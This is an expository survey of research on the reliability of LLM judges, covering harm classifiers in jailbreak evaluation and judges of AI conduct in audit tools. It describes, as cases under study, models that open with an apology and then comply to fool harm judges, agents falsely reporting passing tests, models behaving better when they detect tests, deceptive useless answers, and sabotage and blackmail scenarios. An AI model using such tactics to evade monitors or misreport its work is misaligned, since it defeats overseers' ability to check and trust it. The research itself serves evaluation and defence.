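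Nine judges, given no reference answers, marked free-form answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions. Every judge passed more answers from models similar to it. Some of this was deserved, because the better models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score was still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

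What looks like favouritism may come from shared errors. A judge without a reference has to compare each answer with what it would say itself, so it will accept a wrong answer when it would make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues can't separate this effect from a preference for familiar style, and they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Either way, leaving the judge's own model off a leaderboard doesn't make the judge neutral towards the other models.

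The researchers also compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's similarity to models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, even after the correction for chance. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. All of the models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may not have continued. If it has, a more capable judge will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will be ones that the models it oversees also make.

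### Judges that agree with one another but not with people

Judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, so agreement among them can't show that they are right. Vaugrante and Hagendorff use the majority verdict of 60 judges as the truth for most of their test, which is reasonable when the judges are given the correct answer but much riskier when they aren't.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared agreement among judges with agreement among people. Three people and five judges, including Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and the much older GPT-4, scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. Task quality was the one rubric with verifiable requirements. The researchers class the other two as subjective, though some hallucinations, meaning invented claims, can be checked. These are the average correlations between pairs of raters:

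| Rubric | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Judge–person as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |

On the two subjective rubrics, LLM judges agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. The judges were therefore scoring something consistently, but it only partly matched what the people were scoring. The study can't show whether the judges failed to detect what people noticed or gave it less weight, which is Cao and colleagues' distinction between perception and prioritization.

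The way researchers compute the human comparison can hide the gap. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared each judge with the average of all three people's ratings, the correlation on task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people. But an average of three ratings is less noisy than one person's rating, so the judges had an easier test. GPT-4 had a similar advantage on MT-Bench because it could agree with the majority.

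The gap was wider in a second dataset, which consisted of health questions. When judges picked the better of two answers, their average kappa was 0.445 with one another and 0.128 with people. That dataset doesn't identify individual raters, so it can't show how well people agreed with one another. In the first dataset, the gap varied by language, from large in Bengali to almost none in Telugu, though the samples for single languages were small.

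### Why a panel keeps the common error

Developers often combine several judges so that their mistakes cancel out. Verga and colleagues (2024), cited by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, found that a panel of smaller, more varied judges tracked human ratings better than a single judge and showed less self-preference. Each judge's self-preference favours different answers, so the other judges can outvote it.

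A majority vote among LLM judges can't correct an error that they all make. If three judges are each right on 80% of two-way choices and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. If the judges are still 80% accurate but all fail on the same 10% of items, and their other mistakes are independent, the majority is right only 87% of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind can't raise that above 90%. The judges are unanimous on the items where they all fail, so a developer who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability will be highly confident in those wrong verdicts.

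For scores, a standard formula gives the correlation between one person and the average of k judges:

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

Here r is the correlation between one judge and one person, and c is the correlation between two judges. As k grows, the result approaches r/√c. Applied to the correlations from Mukherjee and colleagues, and to panels of people in the same way, it gives:

| Rubric | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges | One person | Unlimited people |
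|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Hallucinations | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

In their measurements, Mukherjee and colleagues found that two judges were enough to match one person on task quality, while all five fell short on the subjective rubrics. They project that no number of similar judges would close that gap. The formula gives slightly more favorable estimates, with a very large panel roughly matching one person on linguistic acceptability and about eight judges matching one person on hallucinations.

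But comparing a large panel of LLM judges with one person favors the judges, since averaging would help people too. However many judges the panel has, its correlation reaches only 58% of an equally large human panel's on linguistic acceptability and 67% on hallucinations.

Choosing judges from different developers may not help much. In each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar scores on the health questions, the two judges came from different developers. Evidence on whether judges favour their own model family is mixed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which they did, while Mukherjee and colleagues found no such effect. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) also found none in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, but they tested only five judges on two small fine-tuned models and had no expert labels.

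On the health questions, fine-tuning three open judges on human ratings raised their average correlation with people from 0.08 to 0.13, mostly by spreading out the judges' scores. One of the three reached 0.18 when its prompt also included answers that people had already rated.

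## Judging whether a response is harmful

A harm judge is an LLM judge that decides whether a response is safe. Developers use them to measure how well a model refuses dangerous requests, to block harmful outputs, and sometimes to supply the reward in safety training. Some harm judges are general-purpose models with a safety policy in the prompt. Others are guard classifiers, which are smaller models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe.

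There is no answer key for harm, so developers validate LLM judges against human labels, usually on a fixed set of responses. Agreement on such sets is often high. In use, though, the judges also see responses from new models, responses to people trying to get around a model's safeguards, and cases where people disagree about what is safe.

### High agreement on fixed test sets

HarmBench and StrongREJECT, both from 2024, are widely used tests of whether models comply with harmful requests. Each comes with a fine-tuned judge that grades the responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) describes HarmBench's validation set, which has 596 responses, each labelled by three people. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports 82.5% agreement between the HarmBench judge and people on this set.

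Recent general-purpose models often agree well with humans on whether a response is harmful. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compared its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with one person who labelled 185 responses in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two without seeing the judge's verdicts. Cohen's kappa was 0.86 on whether a response gave usable harmful content. *ScopeBench* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to sort 200 responses about cultural norms into appropriate, evasive and harmful. The model's kappa with the human labels was 0.72, close to the 0.78 between two people. It matched the human labels more often for harmful responses (91%) than for evasive ones (80%).

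A high agreement rate can hide errors that nearly all go in the same direction. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human labels on 93% of 200 responses. In 13 of its 14 errors, it labeled a response safe when people had labeled it unsafe. It missed about 12% of the 112 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged only about 1% of the 88 safe ones.

Agreement still depended on which responses researchers chose. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared several judges on another 300 items, including 100 harmless ones from XSTest, a set built to detect excessive caution. The specialised HarmBench judge agreed with people on only 78.3% of the 300, partly because it flagged many of the XSTest items. Two general-purpose models, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, both exceeded 90%.

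### The Coin Flip audit

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do something its training taught it to refuse. Researchers who test models against jailbreaks use harm judges to count how many attempts succeed. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, checked whether the judges are accurate enough for this. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and put them to four open models with 1B to 32B parameters. Sometimes they asked outright, and sometimes software altered the request or tried a large number of variations.
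2. The StrongREJECT judge scored every response from 0 to 1. The researchers kept only those that scored above 0.5, which that judge counts as harmful.
3. People rated these responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.
4. The researchers drew a balanced subset of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and type of attempt. They then compared the human labels with the verdicts of four more judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench judge, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3.

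Guessing gives 50% accuracy on a balanced set, and many of the results were close to that. For responses to direct requests, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of those from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model.

A judge could score badly because its cutoff for calling something harmful is too high or too low. To rule this out, the researchers also computed the AUROC, which is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful response a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff, and random guessing gives 0.5. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the type of attempt, so no cutoff would have made it a good judge of these responses.

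Schwinn and colleagues then asked whether agreement among the judges was a sign that they were right. They measured it with a concordance score:

S = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of judges that call the response harmful. With four judges, S is 1 if they are unanimous, 0.19 if they split three to one and 0 if they split evenly. On several of the 100 requests, the average score was close to 1 but the judges were consistently wrong.

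The researchers also tested how much the judges' errors overlap by measuring each judge's accuracy on the responses that all the other judges had got wrong. Accuracy fell from 54% to 17% for one judge, from 59% to 30% for another and from 51% to 23% for a third. It would have stayed the same if the errors had been independent. Because the errors overlap, a majority vote among these judges would do little to correct them.

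### How false alarms inflate attack success

Researchers usually count a jailbreak as successful on a request if the judge flags any of the responses it produced. This makes false alarms much more important when a method tries many times. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless responses is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

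With a false alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 100 tries and over 99% after 500. One of the methods in the audit made up to 10,000 tries per request. With that many tries, a judge could classify 99% of harmless responses correctly and still mark nearly every request as successful.

To correct for this, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also rated harmful. If a method appears to succeed on 80% of requests but only a quarter of the flagged responses are harmful, its corrected rate is 20%. In one of their comparisons, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction.

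The correction is rough. When a request has produced several flagged responses, at least one may well be harmful even if precision is low. For example, if precision is 25% and errors are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one of five flagged responses is harmful. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses per request.

### Limits of the audit

The paper's claim that judges do little better than a coin flip needs some qualification, mainly because of how the researchers selected the responses. The audit included only responses that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged. This excluded plain refusals, which make up most responses to jailbreak attempts and which any judge should recognise as safe.

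Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a judge flags 90 of those and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so it is right 90% of the time. A second judge with the same overall accuracy then sees only the 180 flagged responses. If it makes the same mistakes as the first, it flags all 180 and classifies half of them correctly. If its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, it classifies about 90% of them correctly.

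A judge could therefore have near-chance accuracy in the audit but high accuracy across all responses. The audit shows that the four judges shared many of the StrongREJECT judge's false alarms, which is a serious problem for jailbreak research, where every reported success is a flagged response. But it can't show how much harm the StrongREJECT judge missed, since nobody labelled the responses it passed.

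The four judges were also old, specialised models from 2023 or 2024, and none was a frontier model. Schwinn and colleagues left out proprietary models because their versions change without notice and because submitting harmful material for judgment often led to account suspensions. GPT-4 did much better than the HarmBench judge on the JailbreakBench items, so the results may be weak evidence about current general-purpose judges.

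The human labels measured whether a model tried to comply, not how dangerous its response was, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. Partial compliance with heavy caveats also counted. A judge that looked for usable harmful content would disagree with some of these labels even if it understood every response. The labels seem fairly consistent, since the researchers reviewed 90 of the outside labelers' ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

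The paper contains several numerical slips. It gives the number of labels as both 6,442 and 6,642. The larger figure is the sum of the 2,370 labels from the researchers and 4,272 from outside labelers. It also swaps two percentages, describing the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The average accuracy of the judges across all requests is 57% in the text and 53% in a caption. None of these slips changes the main finding, but the swapped percentages matter because people considered only 22% of the responses flagged by the StrongREJECT judge to be harmful, not 78%.

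### Frontier judges on hard cases

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of 2026 frontier judges in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained two small chat models with reinforcement learning, using the decision model Jev as the harm judge. Jev returns a probability p that a response is harmful, and its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. A developer can send a response to a stronger judge when Jev's confidence is below a threshold, here 0.93. This saves money, but harmful responses that Jev passes with high confidence never reach the stronger judge. Lee and colleagues call these confident misses.

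Even on WildGuardTest, a fixed test set with human labels, Jev confidently judged 30 of 267 harmful responses to be harmless. It made no confident false alarms. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 15 of the same 30. If the two judges' errors were independent, they would have shared about 3 of these misses.

Two people labelled 200 responses that a Llama model produced late in its training. Ten that Jev had confidently passed received a final label of harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of these ten, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one.

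The labels are too unreliable to show that even frontier models share this weakness. The two annotators had a kappa of only 0.21, and they never both labeled any of the ten responses harmful. When they disagreed, the final label usually came from one designated annotator. Of 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and another guard classifier had flagged, 20 were labeled harmful by at least one annotator, but none by both. The frontier judges may have missed real harm, or they may have agreed with the annotator who had not labeled the response harmful. Ten cases are also very few, so even if the labels were right, a judge that caught one of them could have a true catch rate of up to about 45%.

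The same audit contains some evidence that newer judges are better. On 40 responses that Jev was unsure about, GPT-4o-mini caught 7 of the 9 harmful ones but also flagged 18 of the 31 harmless ones, so it was right on half. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 8 of the 31 harmless ones. Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the 9 harmful responses it caught, so part of the improvement could come from flagging less overall.

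The Coin Flip audit by Schwinn and colleagues examined responses that a judge had flagged, so it could find only false alarms. The ten confident misses add examples of the opposite error, harmful responses that a judge had passed. Neither study tested frontier judges on a large sample of jailbreak responses with reliable human labels, so it remains unclear whether such judges would do much better than the 2024 classifiers.

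Frontier judges can also change their verdicts under pressure. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper from researchers at Meta, tested nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks, including safety and toxicity. The models changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts in response to fixed challenges, and 62% to 91% when another model tried to persuade them. The changes almost always made them less accurate overall. A judge that gives one verdict and isn't questioned about it doesn't face this pressure.

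### Violence and advice in regulated fields

Harm judges may also be more reliable about some kinds of harm than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026) compared responses to two groups of requests. One group concerned overt harm, such as violence and crime. The other asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan.

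GPT-4o-mini wrote all the responses to 56 requests about overt harm and 300 about regulated matters. The researchers translated them from English into five other languages. Six judges then answered yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe. The judges were GPT-4o-mini itself, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Command-A, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The study has no human labels for these responses. It measures consistency, meaning whether judges agree with one another and whether each gives the same verdict on translations of the same text. Judges can be consistent and still all be wrong, but any inconsistency means that at least one verdict is wrong.

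| Safety verdicts compared | Overlap | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Six judges, overt harm, English | 91.95% | 0.60 |
| Six judges, regulated matters, English | 73.77% | −0.04 |
| Command-A across six languages, regulated matters | 98.67% | 0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 across six languages, regulated matters | 80.04% | 0.58 |

Command-A looks almost perfectly consistent by overlap, or percent agreement, at 98.67%, but its alpha is only 0.09 because verdicts drawn at random would agree almost as often. Its verdicts differed 1.33% of the time, and an alpha of 0.09 implies that randomly drawn verdicts would differ about 1.46% of the time. That happens if only about 0.7% of its verdicts, or around 13 of 1,800, are "unsafe".

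Command-A was therefore close to the earlier example of a judge that always answers "safe". When it called a response unsafe in one language, it usually called the same response safe in the others. Haiku's overlap was much lower, but it used both labels often and tended to give the same response the same label across languages.

Haiku also accounts for much of the disagreement between judges on regulated matters. Averaged over all languages, its safety verdicts matched another judge's 45% of the time. The other five judges matched one another about 93% of the time, as calculated from the averages reported for each judge. Haiku called most responses on these matters unsafe and explained that a language model shouldn't give such advice.

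Haiku may have followed the prompt more closely than the other judges did. The prompt lists "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences" as an example of unsafe content. If a developer dropped Haiku because it disagreed with the majority, the remaining panel would look more reliable but might apply the policy less accurately.

The researchers examined some of Gemini's verdicts by hand. In one case, a user supplied a woman's financial details and asked for her credit score, and the response predicted a range of 700 to 750. Gemini rated this response safe in English but unsafe in Hindi, because the response gave a definite prediction with no explanation or disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict. In general, the researchers found that Gemini was better at recognizing appropriate content than at detecting that something was missing.

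The contrast with overt harm is less clear than the alphas suggest. GPT-4o-mini answered most requests about violence and crime with a refusal or a standard disclaimer, so the judges mainly had to recognise refusals. They did so consistently, with an alpha of 0.90 for whether the model had refused. The model refused almost no requests on regulated matters, so there the judges had to assess actual advice. They might have been much less consistent about violence if the model had complied with those requests.

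### Apologies and misleading refusals

Style can change a safety verdict even when the content is the same. Refusals often begin with an apology, so a judge might treat an apology as a sign that the response is safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), whose experiments Schwinn and colleagues summarise, found that adding an apologetic opening without removing any harmful content could shift judges' preferences by as much as 98%, although the typical effect was smaller.

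Not every added sentence has such an effect. Lee and colleagues added an opinion, an appeal to authority or a claim of safety to the end of 801 harmful responses from WildGuardTest. At most 1.7% of Jev's "harmful" verdicts changed, and none of its confident ones did. Jev's instructions are to judge the content and ignore a response's claims about its own safety, which may have helped. An apology at the start also differs from these additions because it makes the whole response look like a refusal.

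A model can learn to use that cue during training. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open guard classifier, they saw signs that the judge was missing more harmful responses. Most of these opened with a refusal and then provided what the user had asked for.

Two models disagreed about whether harm had increased. According to gpt-oss-120b, an open general-purpose model, harmful responses that got past WildGuard became more common in both training runs. In one run, they rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of all responses to harmful requests. Chance could explain the rise in the other run. Qwen3Guard, another guard classifier, found almost no change and labelled only 18 of 310 such responses as unsafe. Nobody labelled the responses by hand, so gpt-oss-120b could be overcautious. But someone who validated WildGuard using only Qwen3Guard would have missed the increase that gpt-oss-120b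 found.

The bias that a polite refusal at the start of a response can create in a harm judge is a harder problem than length bias in judges that compare chat answers. Those judges usually see the longer answer alongside another answer to the same question. A harm judge often sees only one response, and the opening refusal may be its strongest evidence about what follows.

### Answers that only sound harmful

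Judges also make the opposite error, counting a response as harmful when it only sounds dangerous. Panfilov and colleagues (2025), also cited by Schwinn and colleagues, found that models sometimes answer a harmful request with text that appears to comply but is deliberately wrong or useless. Harm judges counted these answers as harmful. A developer who relied on those judges would wrongly think the model had given dangerous help.

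A model can also give such an answer without any attempt to mislead, when it complies but doesn't know enough to be useful. Schwinn and colleagues cite earlier work in which a large share of supposed jailbreak successes were invented or of no practical use. That work suggests judges respond more to malicious-sounding language than to real harmful knowledge.

Whether the judge has made a mistake depends on the purpose of the label. Here are three possible responses to a harmful request:

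| Response | Did the model comply? | Would the answer help someone cause harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with an apology, then gives working instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Gives convincing instructions that don't work | Apparently | No |
| Refuses and explains why | No | No |

Under the labelling rules of the Coin Flip audit, the convincing but useless answer could count as harmful, and a judge that flagged it would then agree with the label. Labelling it harmful would be reasonable if the researchers wanted to know whether a model's refusals had broken down, but it would overstate the danger.

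Ordinary raters may be unable to tell which answers would work. If the judge and the raters both go by how an answer sounds, they will make the same mistakes, and agreement won't reveal them. To detect such mistakes, researchers would need experts to check the content, or a safe substitute task whose answers a program can verify.

Deliberately useless answers also make safety training harder to interpret. A model that learns to give them is less dangerous to the public than one that gives real instructions, but it has learned to mislead its users, and a label of safe or harmful captures neither fact well.

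### Which harm verdicts agreement predicts

A judge may also agree with people because its training taught it the same idea of safety that they were asked to apply. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, human-labelled requests with different definitions of what counts as unsafe. A definition might, for instance, treat sexual content as acceptable or neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. The judges mostly applied their own idea of safety instead of the stated one.

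The judges responded better to new facts. The researchers wrote 194 requests that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, so that a judge might not understand them. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' average F1 score, which both missed harm and false alarms lower, by 0.06. Irrelevant explanations did little damage. A judge's errors can come from missing knowledge, which a developer can supply in the prompt, or from a fixed view of what is safe, which is much harder to change that way.

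Agreement measured under a conventional policy is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will apply an unusual one. A news organisation that permits descriptions of violence, or a service in a country with stricter rules on alcohol, would have to validate the judge again with labels based on its own policy.

Agreement on a fixed test set also doesn't predict what happens when a model trains against the judge. When Lee and colleagues used Jev's probability that a response was safe as the reward, the share of responses that were harmful but confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% in their main run with the Llama model. When they rounded each probability to a yes-or-no verdict, that share rose in both runs, from 2.41% to 3.93% and from 2.00% to 3.74%. The judge was the same in all of these runs, so its accuracy on WildGuardTest could not have predicted the difference. These shares rely on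 Qwen3Guard's labels, and the human audit suggests that such labels greatly overstate the amount of harm, though the direction of the changes may still be correct.

High agreement with humans on a fixed set of responses is a reasonable guide to a judge's competence when the judge has to tell plain refusals from open compliance with an obviously harmful request, the policy matches the one used in validation, and the new responses resemble the validation set. Much routine testing meets these conditions. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that LLM judges are a viable alternative to people for basic security assessments, though it didn't test the judges against attacks.

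Agreement with humans is a poor guide to how well a judge assesses responses selected or optimised to get a particular verdict, advice whose safety depends on what it leaves out, and answers that take expertise to recognise as useless. For these, developers need human labels on both the responses the judge flagged and a sample of those it passed. That sample has to be large because harm is rare among passed responses. In the audit by Lee and colleagues, people considered about 0.1% of the responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard had passed to be harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about one harmful response.

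## Judging AI conduct and alignment research

Harm judges mostly read one response at a time. A judge of AI conduct has to read a record of what a system did, often over many steps, to decide whether it deceived its users or exceeded its instructions. Judging whether a piece of alignment research is sound means assessing an argument that specialists may dispute. The threshold claim depends most on these two kinds of judgment, because they are the ones people would hand over to an overseer, but they are also the ones for which human labels are weakest.

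Suppose an agent ends a long coding session by reporting that all the tests passed. If they failed, the agent may have known and lied, or it may have misread the output. A rater who sees only the final message can't tell a lie or a mistake from a true report. The line that would show which it was may be hard to find among tens of thousands of tokens, or it may be missing from the record.

Few people can assess a new alignment result, and Leike has acknowledged that the experts disagree about a great deal. The author may also be trying to persuade reviewers. Human authors do this too, but training a model on reviewers' approval pushes it towards whatever wins approval, whether or not the work is sound.

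### Petri's judges

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for the kind of alignment audit that Leike described. A researcher writes a short scenario, such as an agent finding evidence of wrongdoing at the company it works for. An auditor model plays the users and simulates the tools, while the model under test, called the target, responds. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, including deception of users, self-preservation and a catch-all for misaligned behaviour.

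The judge has to quote the passages it relies on before it writes its summary, and Anthropic found that this greatly reduced the number of details it invented. Meridian Labs' documentation for the tool, *Inspect Petri*, describes written justifications that cite specific messages. A person can check these citations quickly, but they help much less when the judge misses something, because it won't cite conduct it failed to notice.

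Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so its judges' accuracy matters outside research too. The agreement figures published with the tool compare judge scores with other judge scores, not with human scores. When the same judge scored a transcript twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. With that much noise, a judge's scores could still have a correlation of up to about 0.9 with perfectly reliable human scores, but the published figures don't show how close they come.

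The five judges also differed from one another. One of them, o4-mini, gave mostly 1s and 10s and underrated concerning transcripts. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models, including itself, as less misaligned than the other judges did, while its ratings of the remaining targets were closer to theirs. This could be self-preference, or GPT-5 could have been right about those models. Human labels would help decide between these explanations.

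Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and three newer judges, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but again did not compare the judges' scores with human labels. It mainly addressed a different problem, which is that target models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave better than in real use. If they do, the audit would be misleading even if the judge scored every transcript correctly.

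More realistic scenarios, together with a filter for implausible auditor messages, reduced signs of this recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%. Several targets also took less initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious, and some targets had missed or ignored them. A lower misconduct score therefore didn't necessarily mean that the target behaved better.

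### Forty labelled transcripts

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, did compare judges with people. Bloom is a companion tool to Petri that measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. The researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours such as blackmail, sycophancy and subversion of oversight. Eleven models then scored the same transcripts. These are six of the Spearman correlations with the human labels that Anthropic published, along with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the sample size:

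| Judge | Correlation with human labels | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 to 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.17 to 0.69 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 | −0.09 to 0.52 |

Agreement doesn't simply follow general capability. GPT-5 was newer and generally stronger than Sonnet 3.7, yet its scores correlated less with the labels. Gupta and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that they had refined the judge's prompt by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. A plot of these correlations against capability would therefore partly reflect which models' mistakes the prompt was written to prevent. GPT-5's scores also varied much more than those of the Claude judges across five scorings of the same transcripts, and this noise lowers a correlation.

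The 0.86 correlation may not hold in ordinary audits. The researchers chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than in a batch where nearly every transcript deserves a 1 or a 2. The labels also came from the team that built the judge, so the correlation partly measures how well the prompt conveyed that team's definitions.

Opus 4.1 matched the human labels most consistently on transcripts with very low or very high scores. This is useful because Bloom usually counts a behaviour as present only at a score of 7 or above. The few large disagreements involved borderline behaviour or highly technical transcripts. An overseer of AI research agents would see many technical transcripts.

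Bloom's judge also has information that an overseer would lack. In its sabotage test, the target has a legitimate task and a hidden harmful one, and the judge is told about both. Gupta and colleagues note that this makes judging much easier than monitoring for an unknown kind of sabotage. They also consider Bloom less suitable for checking whether code works or a task was really completed. Judging the agent that claims its tests passed would require such a check.

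### Two checks from 2026

More recent judges have done well on narrower questions of conduct. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models follow research integrity norms when a request pushes them not to. Three people independently labelled 997 responses using the judges' rubric. GPT-5.5 matched the majority label on 90.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.857. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 91.5%, with a kappa of 0.868, but returned no valid verdict on 24 responses. Counting all of those as errors would lower its agreement to about 89%.

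LLM judges and humans agreed least on requests with a covert framing. Humans also agreed least with one another on these requests, so judge error may not account for all of the drop.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) used a judge to look for 11 improper strategies, such as giving false information or impersonating an authority, in records of models trying to persuade. Doctoral students in computer science checked the judge's verdicts on 30 records. They agreed with 95% of the verdicts, and kappa was 0.81.

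Thirty records and 11 strategies make 330 verdicts, so people disagreed with about 16 of them. If the people and the judge found strategies about equally often, those two figures imply that only about 50 verdicts reported a strategy. The check was also not blind, because the students could see the judge's verdicts. On MT-Bench, raters who saw GPT-4's explanation were willing to change their choice in a third of disagreements. A reviewer who starts from the judge's list may also be less likely to notice a strategy the judge missed.

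### Ranking research papers

Conference decisions provide many human judgments about research, but not about whether it is true. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (Epstein, Dwaraknath and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a model to find papers near the acceptance cutoff so that they can get an extra human reviewer. Conferences would not use the model's ranking to decide which papers to accept.

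They had GPT-5-mini make 20,000 comparisons among 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. A Bradley–Terry model then turned the verdicts into a ranking. It gives each paper a score θ, chosen to fit the verdicts as well as possible under this rule:

Pr(paper i beats paper j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

A paper whose score is one point higher than another's should win 73% of their comparisons.

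The ranking placed a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 70.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Doubling the comparisons from 20 to 40 per paper raised this by less than a point, so random noise in the verdicts wasn't the main limit. Finding borderline papers was harder. The 30% of papers that the model ranked nearest the cutoff included 41% of those that were borderline according to human scores and decisions, where a random choice would include 30%. The overlap was greater for top papers.

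In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the same statistic is about 67% when one committee's decisions are used to predict the other's, with ties split evenly. This gives a rough sense of how little agreement even a very good reviewer could expect. It doesn't show that GPT-5-mini matches a committee, because yes-or-no decisions leave many ties, while a full ranking gets credit for finer distinctions. The conferences also had different acceptance rates.

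Epstein and colleagues also compared four judges, all now superseded, on just 20 papers. Each judge picked the ten papers it considered nearest the cutoff. GPT-5 matched about eight of the ten in the human selection, one more than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, while DeepSeek-V3 matched about five. Random picking would match five on average and at least seven about 9% of the time. Epstein and colleagues call the run a sanity check, and its results can't establish how reviewing ability changes with model capability.

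In another small experiment, which bears more directly on soundness, the model saw either the full text or only the abstract of 100 papers. When it had to pick the half nearest the cutoff, its overlap with the human half was about 70% with the full text and 66% with the abstract. Abstracts contain a paper's claims but almost none of its evidence, so most of the model's agreement with human decisions didn't require it to check whether the results were right.

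### The dispute over evaluating alignment research

Critics of the verification asymmetry argue that it fails when authors optimise their work to look good. Suppose a million possible research proposals would convince a particular reviewer, and a thousand of them are sound. A system that searches only for convincing proposals will probably find an unsound one. Searching for an even more convincing proposal helps only if more convincing proposals are also more likely to be sound. The critics conclude that the system needs a reason to aim for the truth that doesn't depend on the reviewer's approval.

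Defenders reply that the same count applies to human authors, yet people do recognise some good research. They add that the count is the same for careless and expert reviewers, although better reviewers clearly accept fewer bad proposals. The critics respond that human authors mostly make honest mistakes, which nobody has selected for their ability to get past a reviewer.

The defenders mainly argue that the difficulty of evaluation varies by field. In mathematics, checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding it, even when nobody has written the theorem in a formal language. In physics and computer science, checking work is also much easier than doing it. In fields that depend entirely on complicated judgments, evaluation may be hardly any easier than doing the work. Some defenders place alignment between these two groups of fields.

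The critics think the example of mathematics supports their side. They argue that evaluation is easy there because mathematicians have precise concepts, and that alignment researchers don't yet have equally precise concepts of things such as deception or human intent. The defenders answer that a good definition is itself easier to recognise than to invent.

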